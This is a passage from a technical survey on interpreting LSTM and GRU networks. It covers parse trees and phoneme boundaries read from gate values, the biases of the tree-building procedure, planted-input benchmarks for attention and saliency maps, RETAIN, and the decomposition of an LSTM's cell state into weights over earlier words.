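The correction suggests that the network uses the information the classifiers found. It relied on knowing the right answer, so it does not show that an LSTM can repair its own errors. The natural test set had only 41 sentences, so the gain there was about three sentences. In the nonsense set of 369 sentences, it was about 18. A useful further check would have been to push the states towards the wrong grammatical number and see whether errors increased.

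The finding that errors begin at the subject seems to conflict with the finding that the two number units, 776 and 988, almost always encode the correct number. One possible reason is that the classifiers take a whole layer as input, including the short-range units, so they can fail even when the number units are correct. The studies also used different sentences: Giulianelli and colleagues took theirs for this analysis from Wikipedia, while Lakretz and colleagues mostly used short templates.

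## Reading phoneme boundaries and parse trees from gates

Lakretz and colleagues found their syntax unit by training a regression model on the hidden state. Other researchers have looked for linguistic structure in the gate values by comparing them with phoneme boundaries or parse trees that people had marked. To judge whether a close match shows that the network discovered the structure, we need to know how well random numbers, or numbers from a simpler source, would have matched.

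### Phoneme boundaries in speech networks

Phonemes are the distinct sounds of a language, such as the three in "cat". Wang, Chung and Lee (2017), in *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small LSTMs and GRUs on 4,620 recordings from TIMIT, a speech collection with marked phoneme boundaries. The networks were not given these boundaries. At each step, they received 39 numbers describing a short slice of sound and had to output the same numbers.

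Wang and colleagues averaged each gate over the layer's 32 units and took the change from one step to the next:

$$\Delta \bar{g}_t = \bar{g}_{t+1} - \bar{g}_t$$

They marked a boundary wherever this change peaked above a threshold, and counted it as correct if it was within 20 milliseconds of a true one. They scored the boundaries by R-value, which penalises marking too many. The penalty is necessary because marking a boundary every 40 milliseconds finds practically all the true ones and gets an F1 of 71%, but an R-value of only 31%.

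| Source of the boundaries | R-value, per cent |
|---|---|
| GRU update gate | 82.5 |
| Clustering, no recurrent network | 81.6 |
| LSTM forget gate | 79.2 |
| GRU reset gate | 78.9 |
| LSTM input gate | 70.8 |
| One boundary every 80 milliseconds | 62.2 |
| LSTM output gate | 62.0 |

Most of the gates carry information about phoneme boundaries, although the output gate does no better than guessing boundaries at regular intervals. But the sound often changes abruptly where two phonemes meet. Since the network computes its gates partly from the current slice of sound, an abrupt change will show up in them whether or not the network treats phonemes as units. Clustering finds the boundaries almost as well without any gates. The network was also trained to reproduce the slice it had just received, which required little memory.

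Wang and colleagues call the finding a correlation. It is still useful in practice, because adding the gate signal to another network's prediction errors raised that network's R-value from 76.1% to 83.2%. To test whether the network uses the gate changes, one could hold the gates steady across each boundary and check whether the reproduced sound gets worse there.

Even the direction of the change is easy to misread, because the LSTM and GRU traces match the same boundaries but describe opposite operations. In the LSTM, boundaries are marked where the forget gate rises, so the network starts to keep more of its memory. In the GRU, they are marked where the update gate falls and the network keeps less, according to the printed equations converted to the convention used here.

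Wu and King (2016), in *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, had already found that the average forget gate activation peaked at phoneme boundaries in an LSTM that generates speech. They did not find this surprising, because the network's input included the boundaries. They also trained versions with one gate fixed at 1 to test which gates the network needed. Listeners preferred the full LSTM to the version without a working forget gate by 74.3% to 20.3%, but had no significant preference between the full LSTM and the versions without a working input or output gate. So this network needs its forget gate, but not necessarily for what the gate does at phoneme boundaries.

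### An LSTM with ranked units

Phrases in a sentence nest inside each other, and linguists show this with a tree or brackets, as in "((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards))". When a large phrase ends, all the smaller phrases inside it have ended too. *Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018) builds this rule into an LSTM, called the ON-LSTM, by ranking its units. The network can clear a high-ranking unit only if it also clears all the units below it.

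An extra gate, the master forget gate, enforces the ranking. It uses a cumulative softmax, or "cumax", which adds up the shares from an ordinary softmax along the ranking:

$$\tilde{f}_t = \text{cumax}(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b), \qquad \text{cumax}(a)_k = \sum_{j \le k} \text{softmax}(a)_j$$

If the shares are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the gate values are 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. They can never fall along the ranking, so low-ranking units lose their content first. A master input gate $\tilde{i}_t$ runs the other way, from 1 down to 0, and controls writing. The two combine with the ordinary forget gate $f_t$ to give the one that multiplies the cell state:

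$$\hat{f}_t = \tilde{f}_t \odot (f_t \odot \tilde{i}_t + 1 - \tilde{i}_t)$$

The master forget gate alone determines how much the cell keeps where $\tilde{i}_t$ is 0, and the ordinary forget gate determines it where both master gates are 1.

To read a tree from a trained network, Shen and colleagues give each word a score for how much the network clears when it reads that word:

$$d_t = D - \sum_{k=1}^{D} \tilde{f}_{t,k}$$

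$D$ is the number of values in the master gate. In the example the score is 4 − 2.7 = 1.3, so the network clears a little over one of the four values. A high score should mean that a large phrase has just ended, so the tree-building procedure splits the sentence just before the word with the highest score. In the right-hand part, it separates that word from everything after it. It then repeats these steps on the pieces until only single words are left.

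### The parsing scores

Shen and colleagues trained a three-layer ON-LSTM to predict the next word of newspaper text, without showing it any parse trees. They compared its trees with linguists' trees for the *Wall Street Journal* (WSJ) test sentences. The F1 score here is calculated over phrases, and a phrase is correct if the linguists' tree also contains it.

| Trees | F1, WSJ test sentences |
|---|---|
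| ON-LSTM, first layer | 20.0 |
| ON-LSTM, second layer | 47.7 |
| ON-LSTM, third layer | 36.6 |
| Random | 18.4 |
| Balanced | 24.5 |
| Always left-branching | 9.0 |
| Always right-branching | 39.8 |

A right-branching tree joins each word to everything after it, as in "(some (trees (grow (branches leftwards))))". English sentences tend to branch this way, so giving every sentence a right-branching tree, regardless of its words, scores 39.8.

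The score of 47.7 was the best at the time for a network trained without trees, and Shen and colleagues took it as evidence that their ranking fits the syntax linguists describe. But only one of the three layers scores higher than the fixed right-branching shape, and identifying that layer required the linguists' trees. Shen and colleagues suggest that the outer layers are too close to the input and output words to learn abstract structure.

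They also tested the design without building trees, by comparing the ON-LSTM with an ordinary LSTM. On subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, the ON-LSTM was right 57% of the time against the ordinary LSTM's 52% for one type of clause, and 66% against 60% for another. It was slightly worse across a prepositional phrase (67% against 68%) and on the short sentences. The ranking seems to help a little with some long-distance agreement, but much less than the tree scores suggest.

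### An earlier model and two baselines

The tree-building procedure came from an earlier model, the PRPN, introduced in *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2017). The PRPN computes a "syntactic distance" between neighbouring words and uses it to limit how far back its attention can reach. On sentences of up to ten words, its trees had an F1 of 70.0, compared with 61.7 for trees that always branch right.

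In *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018) found that the PRPN's training text included the test sentences, though without their trees. They found that keeping these sentences out of training made little difference, and concluded that the model had learned a substantial amount of syntax.

For sentences of all lengths, their table gives the PRPN a score of 37.4 and the always right-branching baseline 16.5. *Ordered Neurons* lists the same 37.4 for the PRPN, but 39.8 for the baseline. The PRPN therefore scores 21 points above the baseline in one table and 2 points below it in the other.

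The likely reason is punctuation. Li, Mou and Keller (2019), in *An Imitation Learning Approach to Unsupervised Parsing*, point out that a full stop belongs at the top of the tree, but a right-branching tree always puts it at the bottom. On another dataset, right-branching trees scored 18.5 with punctuation and 58.5 without it, while the PRPN scored 51.6 with punctuation and 46.0 without it.

Li, Mou and Keller also noticed that the PRPN's reported scores depended on how its trees were built. The main text of the original paper suggests splitting the sentence at the largest distance, then doing the same to both parts, but this method gives poor scores. The published scores came from a version that also separates the first word after each split from the words that follow it, which favours right-branching trees.

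### Trees that the procedure cannot build

*A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) shows that this extra step prevents the procedure from producing some trees, whatever the gate values are. One is the tree given earlier, "((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards))". To split the sentence after "trees", the procedure needs "grow" to have the highest score. It then has to separate "grow" from "branches leftwards", which gives "(grow (branches leftwards))" instead of "((grow branches) leftwards)".

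A five-word sentence has 14 possible binary trees, and the procedure can build 13 of them. For a ten-word sentence, it can build 2,327 of 4,862, slightly less than half, and the share keeps shrinking towards zero as sentences get longer.

The procedure also favours right-branching trees. With three words, a highest score on the first or second word gives "(a (b c))", and only a highest score on the third gives "((a b) c)". If the scores are random, two trees out of three will therefore be right-branching. In longer sentences, random scores also produce a phrase at the end twice as often as an equally long phrase at the start.

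Dyer and colleagues proposed scoring the gaps between words instead of the words. The procedure splits the sentence at the gap with the highest score, and that gap is then in neither part, so it does not constrain the next split. In the example, the procedure would produce the correct tree if the gap after "trees" had the highest score and the gap after "branches" the next highest.

### Random scores as a baseline

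To measure the effect on F1, Dyer and colleagues simulated scores that contain no information:

| Source of the trees | Up to ten words | WSJ test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores, original procedure | 37.5 | 19.9 |
| All binary trees equally likely | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| Random scores, mirror-image procedure | 31.6 | 16.8 |

With random scores, the bias adds only 1.6 points on the WSJ test sentences, so it cannot by itself have produced the ON-LSTM's 47.7. It could add more when the scores carry some information, which this test doesn't measure.

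Dyer and colleagues also applied the procedure to an ordinary two-layer LSTM, scoring each word by the sum of the network's forget gates. The trees had an F1 of 47.0, almost the same as the ON-LSTM's, although this network doesn't rank its units. An F1 at this level therefore doesn't require ranked gates. Dyer and colleagues describe the sum as a measure of forgetting, but with the usual equations a high sum means that the network keeps more, and they don't mention reversing the values.

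With the mirror-image procedure, the ordinary LSTM's score fell to 33.8. The 13-point drop can't all be attributed to the bias, because the mirror image also moves each split from before the highest-scoring word to after it. If a high score marks the start of a new phrase, this puts the boundary in the wrong place.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, turned the random-score test into a general method. They reversed the word order of English, which also reverses its trees, and compared F1 on the two versions. An unbiased procedure should do equally well on both. With random scores, F1 was 3.2 points higher on normal English for the ON-LSTM's procedure and 10.7 points higher for a procedure designed for another model. A procedure that scores gaps showed practically no difference.

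They found that the format of an attention map can add its own bias. If each word can attend only to the text before it, the map contains a pattern even before training. When they filled such maps with random weights, even the unbiased procedure scored 20.4 on English and 13.2 on reversed English.

The same check applies whenever someone reads boundaries, phrases or memory spans from a gate visualisation. Researchers should put random numbers of the same format through the same procedure, choosing the threshold and layer in the same way. They should also score a fixed answer that ignores the network, such as a boundary every 80 milliseconds or a right-branching tree. The gates contribute at most the difference between their score and the best score from these baselines.

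### Responses and later work

Yikang Shen, who led the work on both models, co-authored *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Better Language Modeling* (Du, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Its tree-building procedure splits the sentence only at the gaps between words, from the largest distance down, without the extra step. Dyer and colleagues had proposed this kind of procedure, which can build every binary tree.

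Du and colleagues chose the ON-LSTM because it had the best results among models based on syntactic distances. Training its master forget gates to follow the linguists' trees barely improved its word predictions. Predictions improved more when they added a second set of master gates for the trees and left the original set free for prediction (a perplexity of 55.7, against 56.2 for the original ON-LSTM). This suggests that the pattern of forgetting most useful for prediction is related to the linguists' trees but different from them.

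In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020) extract parse trees from Transformers with a procedure that favours neither left- nor right-branching trees. They add any preference for right-branching as a separate, explicit term. Their baselines include a network with random weights.

In *The Limitations of Limited Context for Constituency Parsing*, Li and Risteski (2021) prove that the ON-LSTM's master forget gates could in principle encode any binary tree, provided that the parsing procedure splits at the gaps between words. But the ON-LSTM computes its gates from left to right, which limits the trees it can encode in practice. In "I drink coffee with milk", the words "coffee with milk" form a phrase, so the split before "coffee" must come before the split before "with". In "I drink coffee with friends", the order is reversed. The network computes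 the scores for "coffee" and "with" before it reaches the last word, so they are identical in both sentences, and at least one of the two trees must be wrong.

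## Tests where the relevant inputs are known in advance

A network may predict words well without following a linguist's syntax tree, so the tree may not show which inputs the network uses. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by constructing data in which a few inputs determine the answer and the rest are noise. They train a network until it solves the task, then check whether the visualisation marks those few inputs. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) instead modified existing datasets so that the relevant inputs were known. They found deficiencies in both saliency maps and attention, and recommended testing every new method this way before deployment.

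The test means little if the network performs at chance, because such a network has not found the relevant inputs and a map that ignores them may describe it correctly. If the network does well on new data, researchers usually assume that it relies on the planted inputs, because only those inputs are meant to indicate the answer. Baer (2026) warns in *xaitimesynth* that the procedure that generates the data may leave some other difference between the classes, such as in their signal statistics, and that the network may use that instead.

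### Learning when to keep and when to write

Fan and colleagues' task leaves little room for such shortcuts. The label depends on whether the first and last tokens of a sequence are equal, and knowing only one of them leaves the chance of equality at 50%. In the main version, both tokens are drawn from either 0 and 1 or 2 and 3, and the label gives both the pair used and whether the tokens are equal. Random guessing among the four labels scores 25%. A network that retains only the last token can identify the pair but not whether the tokens are equal, so it scores 50%.

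Fan and colleagues trained GRUs and LSTMs with ten units each on five generated datasets, using five random starting points per dataset, for a total of 25 runs per setting. When the informative tokens were at the two ends of every training sequence, accuracy fell to about 50% as the sequences grew longer. The networks had failed at the part of the task that needs a long memory. In a simpler version with only the tokens 0 and 1, where 50% is chance, the LSTM also fell to about 50%, while Mamba, a newer recurrent design, stayed above 80% on average.

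The gated networks did much better when 20% of the training sequences had both informative tokens within the last ten positions. Average accuracy in the four-label task was then about 90% or higher at every length, although all the test sequences still had their informative tokens at the two ends. A simple recurrent network without gates stayed near 50% on long sequences, even with 24 units.

The equations explain why the short examples help. If $L$ is the error at the end of the sequence, the signal that teaches the update gate at step $t$ is

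$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} \odot (h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t)$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial h_t$ is propagated back from the last step to step $t$, and it usually shrinks along the way. Gates can limit this shrinkage, but the network has to learn the right gate values from the same shrinking gradient. In one GRU run on 100-token sequences without short examples, the largest gradient recorded at the start of the sequence was about $10^{-12}$. In a successful run with short examples, it was between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. Because the gates use the same weights at every position, weights learned from short examples also apply to long ones.

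Some of this learning carries over between tokens. When only the pair 2 and 3 had short examples, accuracy on the pair 0 and 1 also rose, to about 70–85% on longer sequences. What carries over is probably the ability to keep memory unchanged while reading irrelevant tokens, which both pairs require.

### Gate values and actual changes of state

Fan and colleagues then tracked the update gate during training in the simpler version, with 100 tokens per sequence. Every three epochs (passes through the training data), they averaged the gate's value over all ten units and all occurrences of each kind of token. In the successful GRU run, the average rose on irrelevant tokens and fell on informative ones, so the network kept its old state when it read an irrelevant token and wrote new content when it read an informative one. In the failed run, the averages for the two kinds of token were not clearly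 separated.

Gate traces are usually read as showing that the network retains what matters and ignores the rest, and these tests require it to do that. But knowing the relevant inputs in advance doesn't prove that the gates work this way. A network could also solve the task by rewriting the stored token at every step, and its update gate might then stay low throughout.

In an LSTM, new content can cancel the old even when the forget gate is fully open, so Fan and colleagues warn that the gate's average does not determine whether the state is preserved. They therefore measured the change in the hidden state directly, as the length of the difference between one step and the next:

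$$\lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert_2$$

In the successful GRU run, changes at irrelevant tokens first grew, then fell sharply around the time the network began to solve the long sequences. Changes at informative tokens remained larger. The successful LSTM run showed a similar separation, but the network without gates did not.

This measure covers the combined effect of all the gates, but a long sequence has 98 irrelevant tokens, and 98 small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one. The comparison also mixes up the kind of token with its position, because one of the two informative tokens in a long example always comes first. The previous state is zero at that point, so the measured change is the size of the new state.

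The gate and state plots come from single runs, unlike the accuracy figures. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the causal role of the gate pattern, and suggest intervening on the learned gates. One could, for example, hold the update gate at its overall average on every token and check whether accuracy on long sequences drops sharply.

### Attention in forecasting networks

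Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, planted the answers in groups of time series. They generated each series by a formula that fixes which series, and which earlier time steps, determine its next value. In one dataset, each of five series depends only on its own past:

$$x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-3} + 0.5\,x_{t-7} + \text{noise}$$

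A correct attention map for this dataset puts the weight on the series itself, and on the values three and seven steps back.

They tested three recurrent forecasters with attention. Seq2graph uses GRUs, while DA-RNN and IMV-LSTM use LSTMs. IMV-LSTM keeps a separate row of its hidden state for each series, so information from different series does not mix before attention. A fourth forecaster, TCDF, is convolutional. The table gives the average squared forecasting error on four of the datasets. The last column is for ES-RNN, a forecaster without attention that uses only past values of the series it predicts.

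| What determines the next value | seq2graph | IMV-LSTM | DA-RNN | ES-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The series' own past | 0.011 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| The other of two series | 0.00032 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 | 0.00045 |
| The first of five series | 0.0020 | 0.0014 | 0.0023 | 0.0178 |
| A rule that switches between series | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Barić and colleagues conclude that most of the models forecast well but often give the wrong explanation. The errors in the table suggest that the models forecast well in only some of the cases where their explanations were wrong.

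On the series that depend only on their own past, seq2graph's average attention weights were between 0.18 and 0.22. Equal weights across the five series would be 0.2, so the map contained almost no information. But seq2graph's error on these series was about seven times DA-RNN's, so it may not have learned the rule well. The map for the two series that drive each other is stronger evidence against seq2graph, because its forecasts for them were fairly good, yet its attention favoured the first series whichever of the two it was predicting.

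In a test where the first of five series drives all the others, DA-RNN's attention weights were nearly equal, with the first series weighted only slightly more. Its error was still about an eighth of ES-RNN's, so it must have used information from other series. DA-RNN multiplies the inputs by the attention weights and then passes them to an LSTM with its own weights, which can suppress four of the series even if the attention weights are equal.

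IMV-LSTM was the only model whose maps were correct for most datasets. Its map was wrong for the dataset with a switching rule, in which two of the four series follow either the first or the last series, depending on an earlier value of the first. The map showed these two series as depending mainly on their own past. But the model's forecasts on this dataset were no better than those of ES-RNN, which uses only a series' own past, so the map may have correctly shown what the model computed.

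Accurate forecasts don't guarantee that a model uses the planted inputs. In another dataset, two series follow the logistic map, $x_t = r\,x_{t-k}(1 - x_{t-k})$, where $k$ is a fixed delay, and a third is the average of earlier values of those two. With $r$ at 1.5, the values soon settle at one third, and a model can then forecast them by copying any past value. IMV-LSTM forecast these series almost perfectly, but its attention map was completely wrong. With $r$ at about 3.57, where the series become chaotic, the map was correct for the two logistic series but still wrong for the third, although the error over all three was only 0.00009.

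All three recurrent models also favoured time steps at the beginning or end of the input window, whatever the planted delays were. Barić and colleagues suspect that the recurrent layers cause this. We would expect this if the state at the end of the window summarises the earlier steps. For DA-RNN, they conclude that attention over time cannot be traced back to individual inputs, because an LSTM has already processed them.

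Two of the researchers, Barić and Horvatić, have since moved away from attention, partly because its weights generally have no sign. Their *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems* (2026) presents a model that computes a signed coefficient for each series and delay. In the forecast, this coefficient directly multiplies the input.

A planted test can also be too easy, or its result judged too loosely. Schockaert, Leperlier and Moawad (2020), in *Attention Mechanism for Multivariate Time Series Recurrent Model Interpretability*, built an LSTM with attention to forecast the temperature of iron from a blast furnace. They tested it on one artificial dataset, in which series B is a tenth of series A three hours earlier, and the network had to predict B three hours ahead. The attention map highlighted two earlier slopes in A, which they judged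 to be correct. By their formula, however, B in three hours is a tenth of A now, so the latest value of A is enough. That value can reach the output through the latest hidden state, which bypasses the attention layer. The test therefore gives little support to their finding that attention on the real furnace data agreed with known relations in the process.

### Saliency maps of the same kind of data

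Some researchers recommend saliency methods over attention for identifying which inputs mattered. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested these methods on LSTMs and other networks, using data in which they had planted the relevant inputs. Each example is a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps, filled with noise. In most datasets, they added 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They reported results only for networks with an accuracy above 95%, so these networks had learned the task.

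One study tested saliency maps by replacing the highest-ranked input values, each a single feature at a single time step, with fresh noise from the process that had generated the data. This kept the inputs similar to those the network was trained on. The LSTM's accuracy fell in much the same way when the values to replace were chosen at random. Across the networks, the maps often identified the right time steps but highlighted almost every feature at those steps, including uninformative ones.

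The structure of a gradient may partly explain this. In an LSTM, the gradient for any feature at step $t$ is a signal sent back from the output to step $t$, multiplied by that feature's weights. If the step matters a lot, the signal is strong for all 50 features.

Ismail and colleagues note that a network may not need all the informative cells. In the simplest datasets, with Gaussian noise of unit variance, adding up three informative cells classifies about 96% of the examples correctly. A faithful map could therefore leave most of the block dark, but this redundancy would not explain a map that highlights uninformative cells.

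The benchmark also points to a general problem with removal tests. In most cases, the saliency methods whose chosen cells reduced accuracy fastest when removed were among the worst at identifying the planted cells. A steep drop in accuracy shows that the network needs some of the cells a map highlights, but the rest of the map may still be wrong.

Ismail and colleagues substantially improved the maps by scoring time steps and features separately. They masked each time step in turn and measured how much the whole saliency map changed. At the steps with the largest effects, they did the same for each feature. They then multiplied the two scores to get the final score for each feature at each time step.

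### RETAIN and claims about patients

Researchers have also used recurrent attention to support claims about medicine. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) presented a network that predicts heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded at a patient's past visits. They trained and tested it on 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who developed heart failure above a random patient who did not, was 0.8705. An ordinary two-layer GRU scored 0.8706 and logistic regression 0.7900.

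RETAIN avoids the mixing of hidden states that makes ordinary attention hard to interpret. It represents each visit by the sum of the learned vectors $e_k$ of its recorded codes, without any recurrence. Two recurrent networks read the visits from latest to earliest, but they only produce weights: one number $\alpha_j$ for each visit and a vector $\beta_j$ for the entries of its representation. With an output vector $w$, the contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$ to the score is

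$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\; w \cdot (\beta_j \odot e_k)\; x_{j,k}$$

where $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if the visit includes the code and 0 otherwise. The contributions and a constant add up exactly to the score that the sigmoid function turns into a risk. They can be negative, unlike ordinary attention weights.

The evidence that these contributions make sense is a case study of one patient. Old skin problems contributed little to the predicted risk, and recent heart problems contributed a lot. When Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to the record, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. This shows only how the model responds to records that list these drugs. Choi and colleagues write that it suggests proper medication can help the patient reduce the risk of heart failure, but the experiment did not change the patient's treatment.

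The formula holds the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, but in the same experiment the recurrent networks recalculated them when the drugs were added. This also lowered the contributions of heart valve disease and an irregular heartbeat at the last visit, so part of the drugs' effect appears in the plot under other codes. The contributions break down one score exactly, but they don't predict how that score would change if a code were missing.

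Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, later tested RETAIN on data with planted relevant inputs. In the simplest test, the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of three series, so the map should mark that spike. They measured how often a relevant cell in the map scored higher than an irrelevant one, which would be 0.5 for random maps. RETAIN got 0.249, while the other methods all got above 0.92. On two harder datasets, RETAIN got 0.510 and 0.521, and most of the other methods were not much better.

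These figures are weaker evidence against RETAIN than they seem. The other methods explained a separate recurrent network that had learned the spike task almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. RETAIN explains only its own predictions, so the other network's success does not show that RETAIN had learned the task.

The planted answer is also debatable in one of the harder datasets. There the label at every step depends on the current value of one series, and the relevant series switches from time to time. Tonekaboni and colleagues count only the moment of the switch as important. They criticise attention for marking the right series for as long as it determines the label, though this would be a reasonable map given the formula that generates the labels. Their own method, which scored best, detects sudden shifts in the prediction and so suits their definition.

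In real patient data, the relevant inputs are not known in advance. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, used 14 methods, including RETAIN, to explain predictions of circulatory failure for two intensive-care patients. After the onset of failure, RETAIN marked nearly all the features as important. This is of little use to a doctor, but it could still describe the model accurately.

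### A gate that ranked the most useful feature last

In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned gate values can serve as importance scores. They used a mathematical model of brain tissue to simulate EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They then trained a network to recover four of the model's settings.

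The network receives seven statistics for each of five electrodes, such as the signal's total power and dominant frequency. A small feedforward network computes one gate value between 0 and 1 for each statistic and multiplies the statistic by it. The results go to a neural spline flow, a network that estimates how probable different settings are. The full network is not recurrent, so it has no memory and each gate acts only once.

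For comparison, they removed one statistic at a time, retrained the network from scratch, and measured the fall in $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true settings that the estimates explain. Removing total power lowered $R^2$ by 0.210, five times as much as removing any other statistic. Ranked by gate, total power came last of the seven statistics when the gates were independent, and second to last when they had to sum to 1. Over nine training runs, the average rank correlation between the two measures of importance was −0.61 for independent gates and −0.56 for gates that had to sum to 1.

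Retraining measures how well the other statistics can make up for a missing one, which is not quite the same as how much the original network relied on it. If two statistics overlap, both could look unimportant even if the network uses both. However, it seems safe to conclude that the network with independent gates used total power, because its $R^2$ was 0.792, while the networks retrained without total power averaged about 0.58.

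Part of the disagreement comes from the importance score, which Deshmukh and colleagues calculated by multiplying each gate value by the size of the statistic. With the gate values alone, the correlations were weaker but still negative, at −0.30 and −0.21. The researchers did not establish what the gate values tracked instead.

Later layers may be undoing the gating. If a gate halves a statistic, the next layer can double that statistic's weight, and the output stays the same. An LSTM's output gate can be misread in the same way, since the layers that receive the hidden state can amplify an entry that the gate has made small. They are much less able to undo a low forget gate, because its effect compounds at every step.

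## Turning LSTM gates into weights over earlier words

Multiplying an LSTM's forget gates over several steps gives the share of its memory that survives them. Multiplying this share by an earlier word's input gate gives a weight for that word. Researchers have drawn these weights as maps that look much like attention maps, although the network has no attention layer.

### From gates to a weighted sum

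Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, derive the weights from the rule that updates the cell state:

$$c_t = i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$

The old cell state $c_{t-1}$ follows the same rule, so we can keep substituting until we reach the start of the text, where the cell is empty. For the third word this gives

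$$c_3 = i_3 \odot \tilde{c}_3 + f_3 \odot c_2$$
$$c_3 = i_3 \odot \tilde{c}_3 + f_3 \odot i_2 \odot \tilde{c}_2 + f_3 \odot f_2 \odot c_1$$
$$c_3 = i_3 \odot \tilde{c}_3 + f_3 \odot i_2 \odot \tilde{c}_2 + f_3 \odot f_2 \odot i_1 \odot \tilde{c}_1$$

and for any word $t$

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j^t \odot \tilde{c}_j, \qquad w_j^t = i_j \odot f_{j+1} \odot f_{j+2} \odot \cdots \odot f_t$$

Here $\tilde{c}_j$ is the candidate, or new content, that the network computes at word $j$. Its weight is the input gate at that word multiplied by every later forget gate. The table works this out for a single unit after three words:

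| Word | Input gate | Forget gate | Content | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | – | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.4275 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.56 |

The contributions add up to the cell's value, −0.427. The first word has over four times the weight of the second but contributes less than half as much, because its content is small. The third word's contribution has the opposite sign to the other two, which the weights cannot show because they are never negative.

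Levy and colleagues list three ways these weights differ from attention. Each unit has its own weight for each word. The weights need not sum to 1 (here they sum to 1.33). A word's weight can never rise again once it has fallen, which favours recent words. In a GRU, $1 - z_j$ takes the place of the input gate, and the weights sum to 1 if we count the weight left on the starting state. The same expansion works for Mamba.

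### Heatmaps and arrows

Levy and colleagues plotted the weights as a heatmap by reducing them to one number per pair of words, the square root of the sum of the squared weights across all units. In a language model, common function words lost their weight quickly, while rarer words that signal the topic kept it over long distances. In a network trained to find grammatical relations, function words that help to determine the syntax were more likely to keep their weight. The words a network discards therefore seem to depend on its task. The language model result also fits Khandelwal and colleagues' finding that removing distant function words hardly affects an LSTM's predictions.

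The combined number leaves out the content, which is also the weakness of the example above. It also gives the same shade to a word with a weight of 1 in one unit and a word with 0.1 in each of a hundred units.

Lee, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2017), in *Recurrent Additive Networks*, drew arrows instead of a heatmap. Their network is a simplified LSTM with no output gate, whose content is a linear function of the current word alone. Each word $t$ has an arrow to its "most influential" predecessor:

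$$v_t = \underset{j<t}{\text{argmax}}\; \max_m\; w_j^t(m)$$

where $m$ runs over the units. In four example sentences, the arrows link verbs to their subjects and objects, and nouns in relative clauses to the nouns that the clauses describe.

Taking the maximum over units hides nearly everything about how widely the network stores a word. A word with a weight of 0.99 in one unit and 0 in all the others gets the arrow ahead of a word with 0.95 in every unit. The unit with the highest weight may hold content close to zero, or the output layer may ignore it. The networks tested had 650 or more units per layer, so most recent words probably have a weight near 1 in at least one unit, and an arrow may depend on a difference like that between 0.998 and 0.997. Every word after the first gets exactly one arrow, whether it depends on many earlier words or on none. Lee and colleagues call the picture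 only a glimpse of what the network captures. They did not count how often the arrows match grammatical relations, or how often arrows to the preceding word would match them.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Simplifying Neural Machine Translation with Addition-Subtraction Twin-Gated Recurrent Networks*, used similar arrows for a translator. Their network computes one vector from the current word, $p_t = W_x x_t$, and one from the old state, $q_t = W_h h_{t-1}$, and gets both gates from these:

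$$i_t = \sigma(p_t + q_t), \qquad f_t = \sigma(p_t - q_t), \qquad h_t = i_t \odot p_t + f_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

This network scored 22.48 BLEU on English–German translation, against 22.96 for an LSTM. In the one German sentence they show, an arrow links "Parteien" (parties) to "unglücklichen" (unhappy), the adjective that describes it. They conclude that such dependencies make the network more interpretable than an LSTM or GRU.

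However, the picture leaves out a large part of the sum. At every step, the translator's state takes in the previous German word and a context vector from attention over the English sentence. Multiplying out the gates gives weights for both inputs, but the arrows connect only German words. "Parteien" may depend more on its English source word than on any earlier German word.

Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.98 between the average input gate and the average forget gate, so on average the network erases more when it writes more. Because these averages are taken over all the units, individual units may behave differently.

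### When the weights are exact

The weighted sum is exact for any LSTM, but it is a sum over contents, not over words. Lee and colleagues point out that an ordinary LSTM's cell state is not a weighted sum of its inputs, because the content at each step also depends on the previous hidden state. In "not good", the word "not" can influence the memory in at least three ways:

- It can write content of its own, which the weight on "not" covers.
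- It can change the content that the network writes at "good". The map then credits "good" with the effect.
- It can change the gates, for example by closing the input gate at "good". The map then shows a low weight on "good" but doesn't show that "not" caused it.

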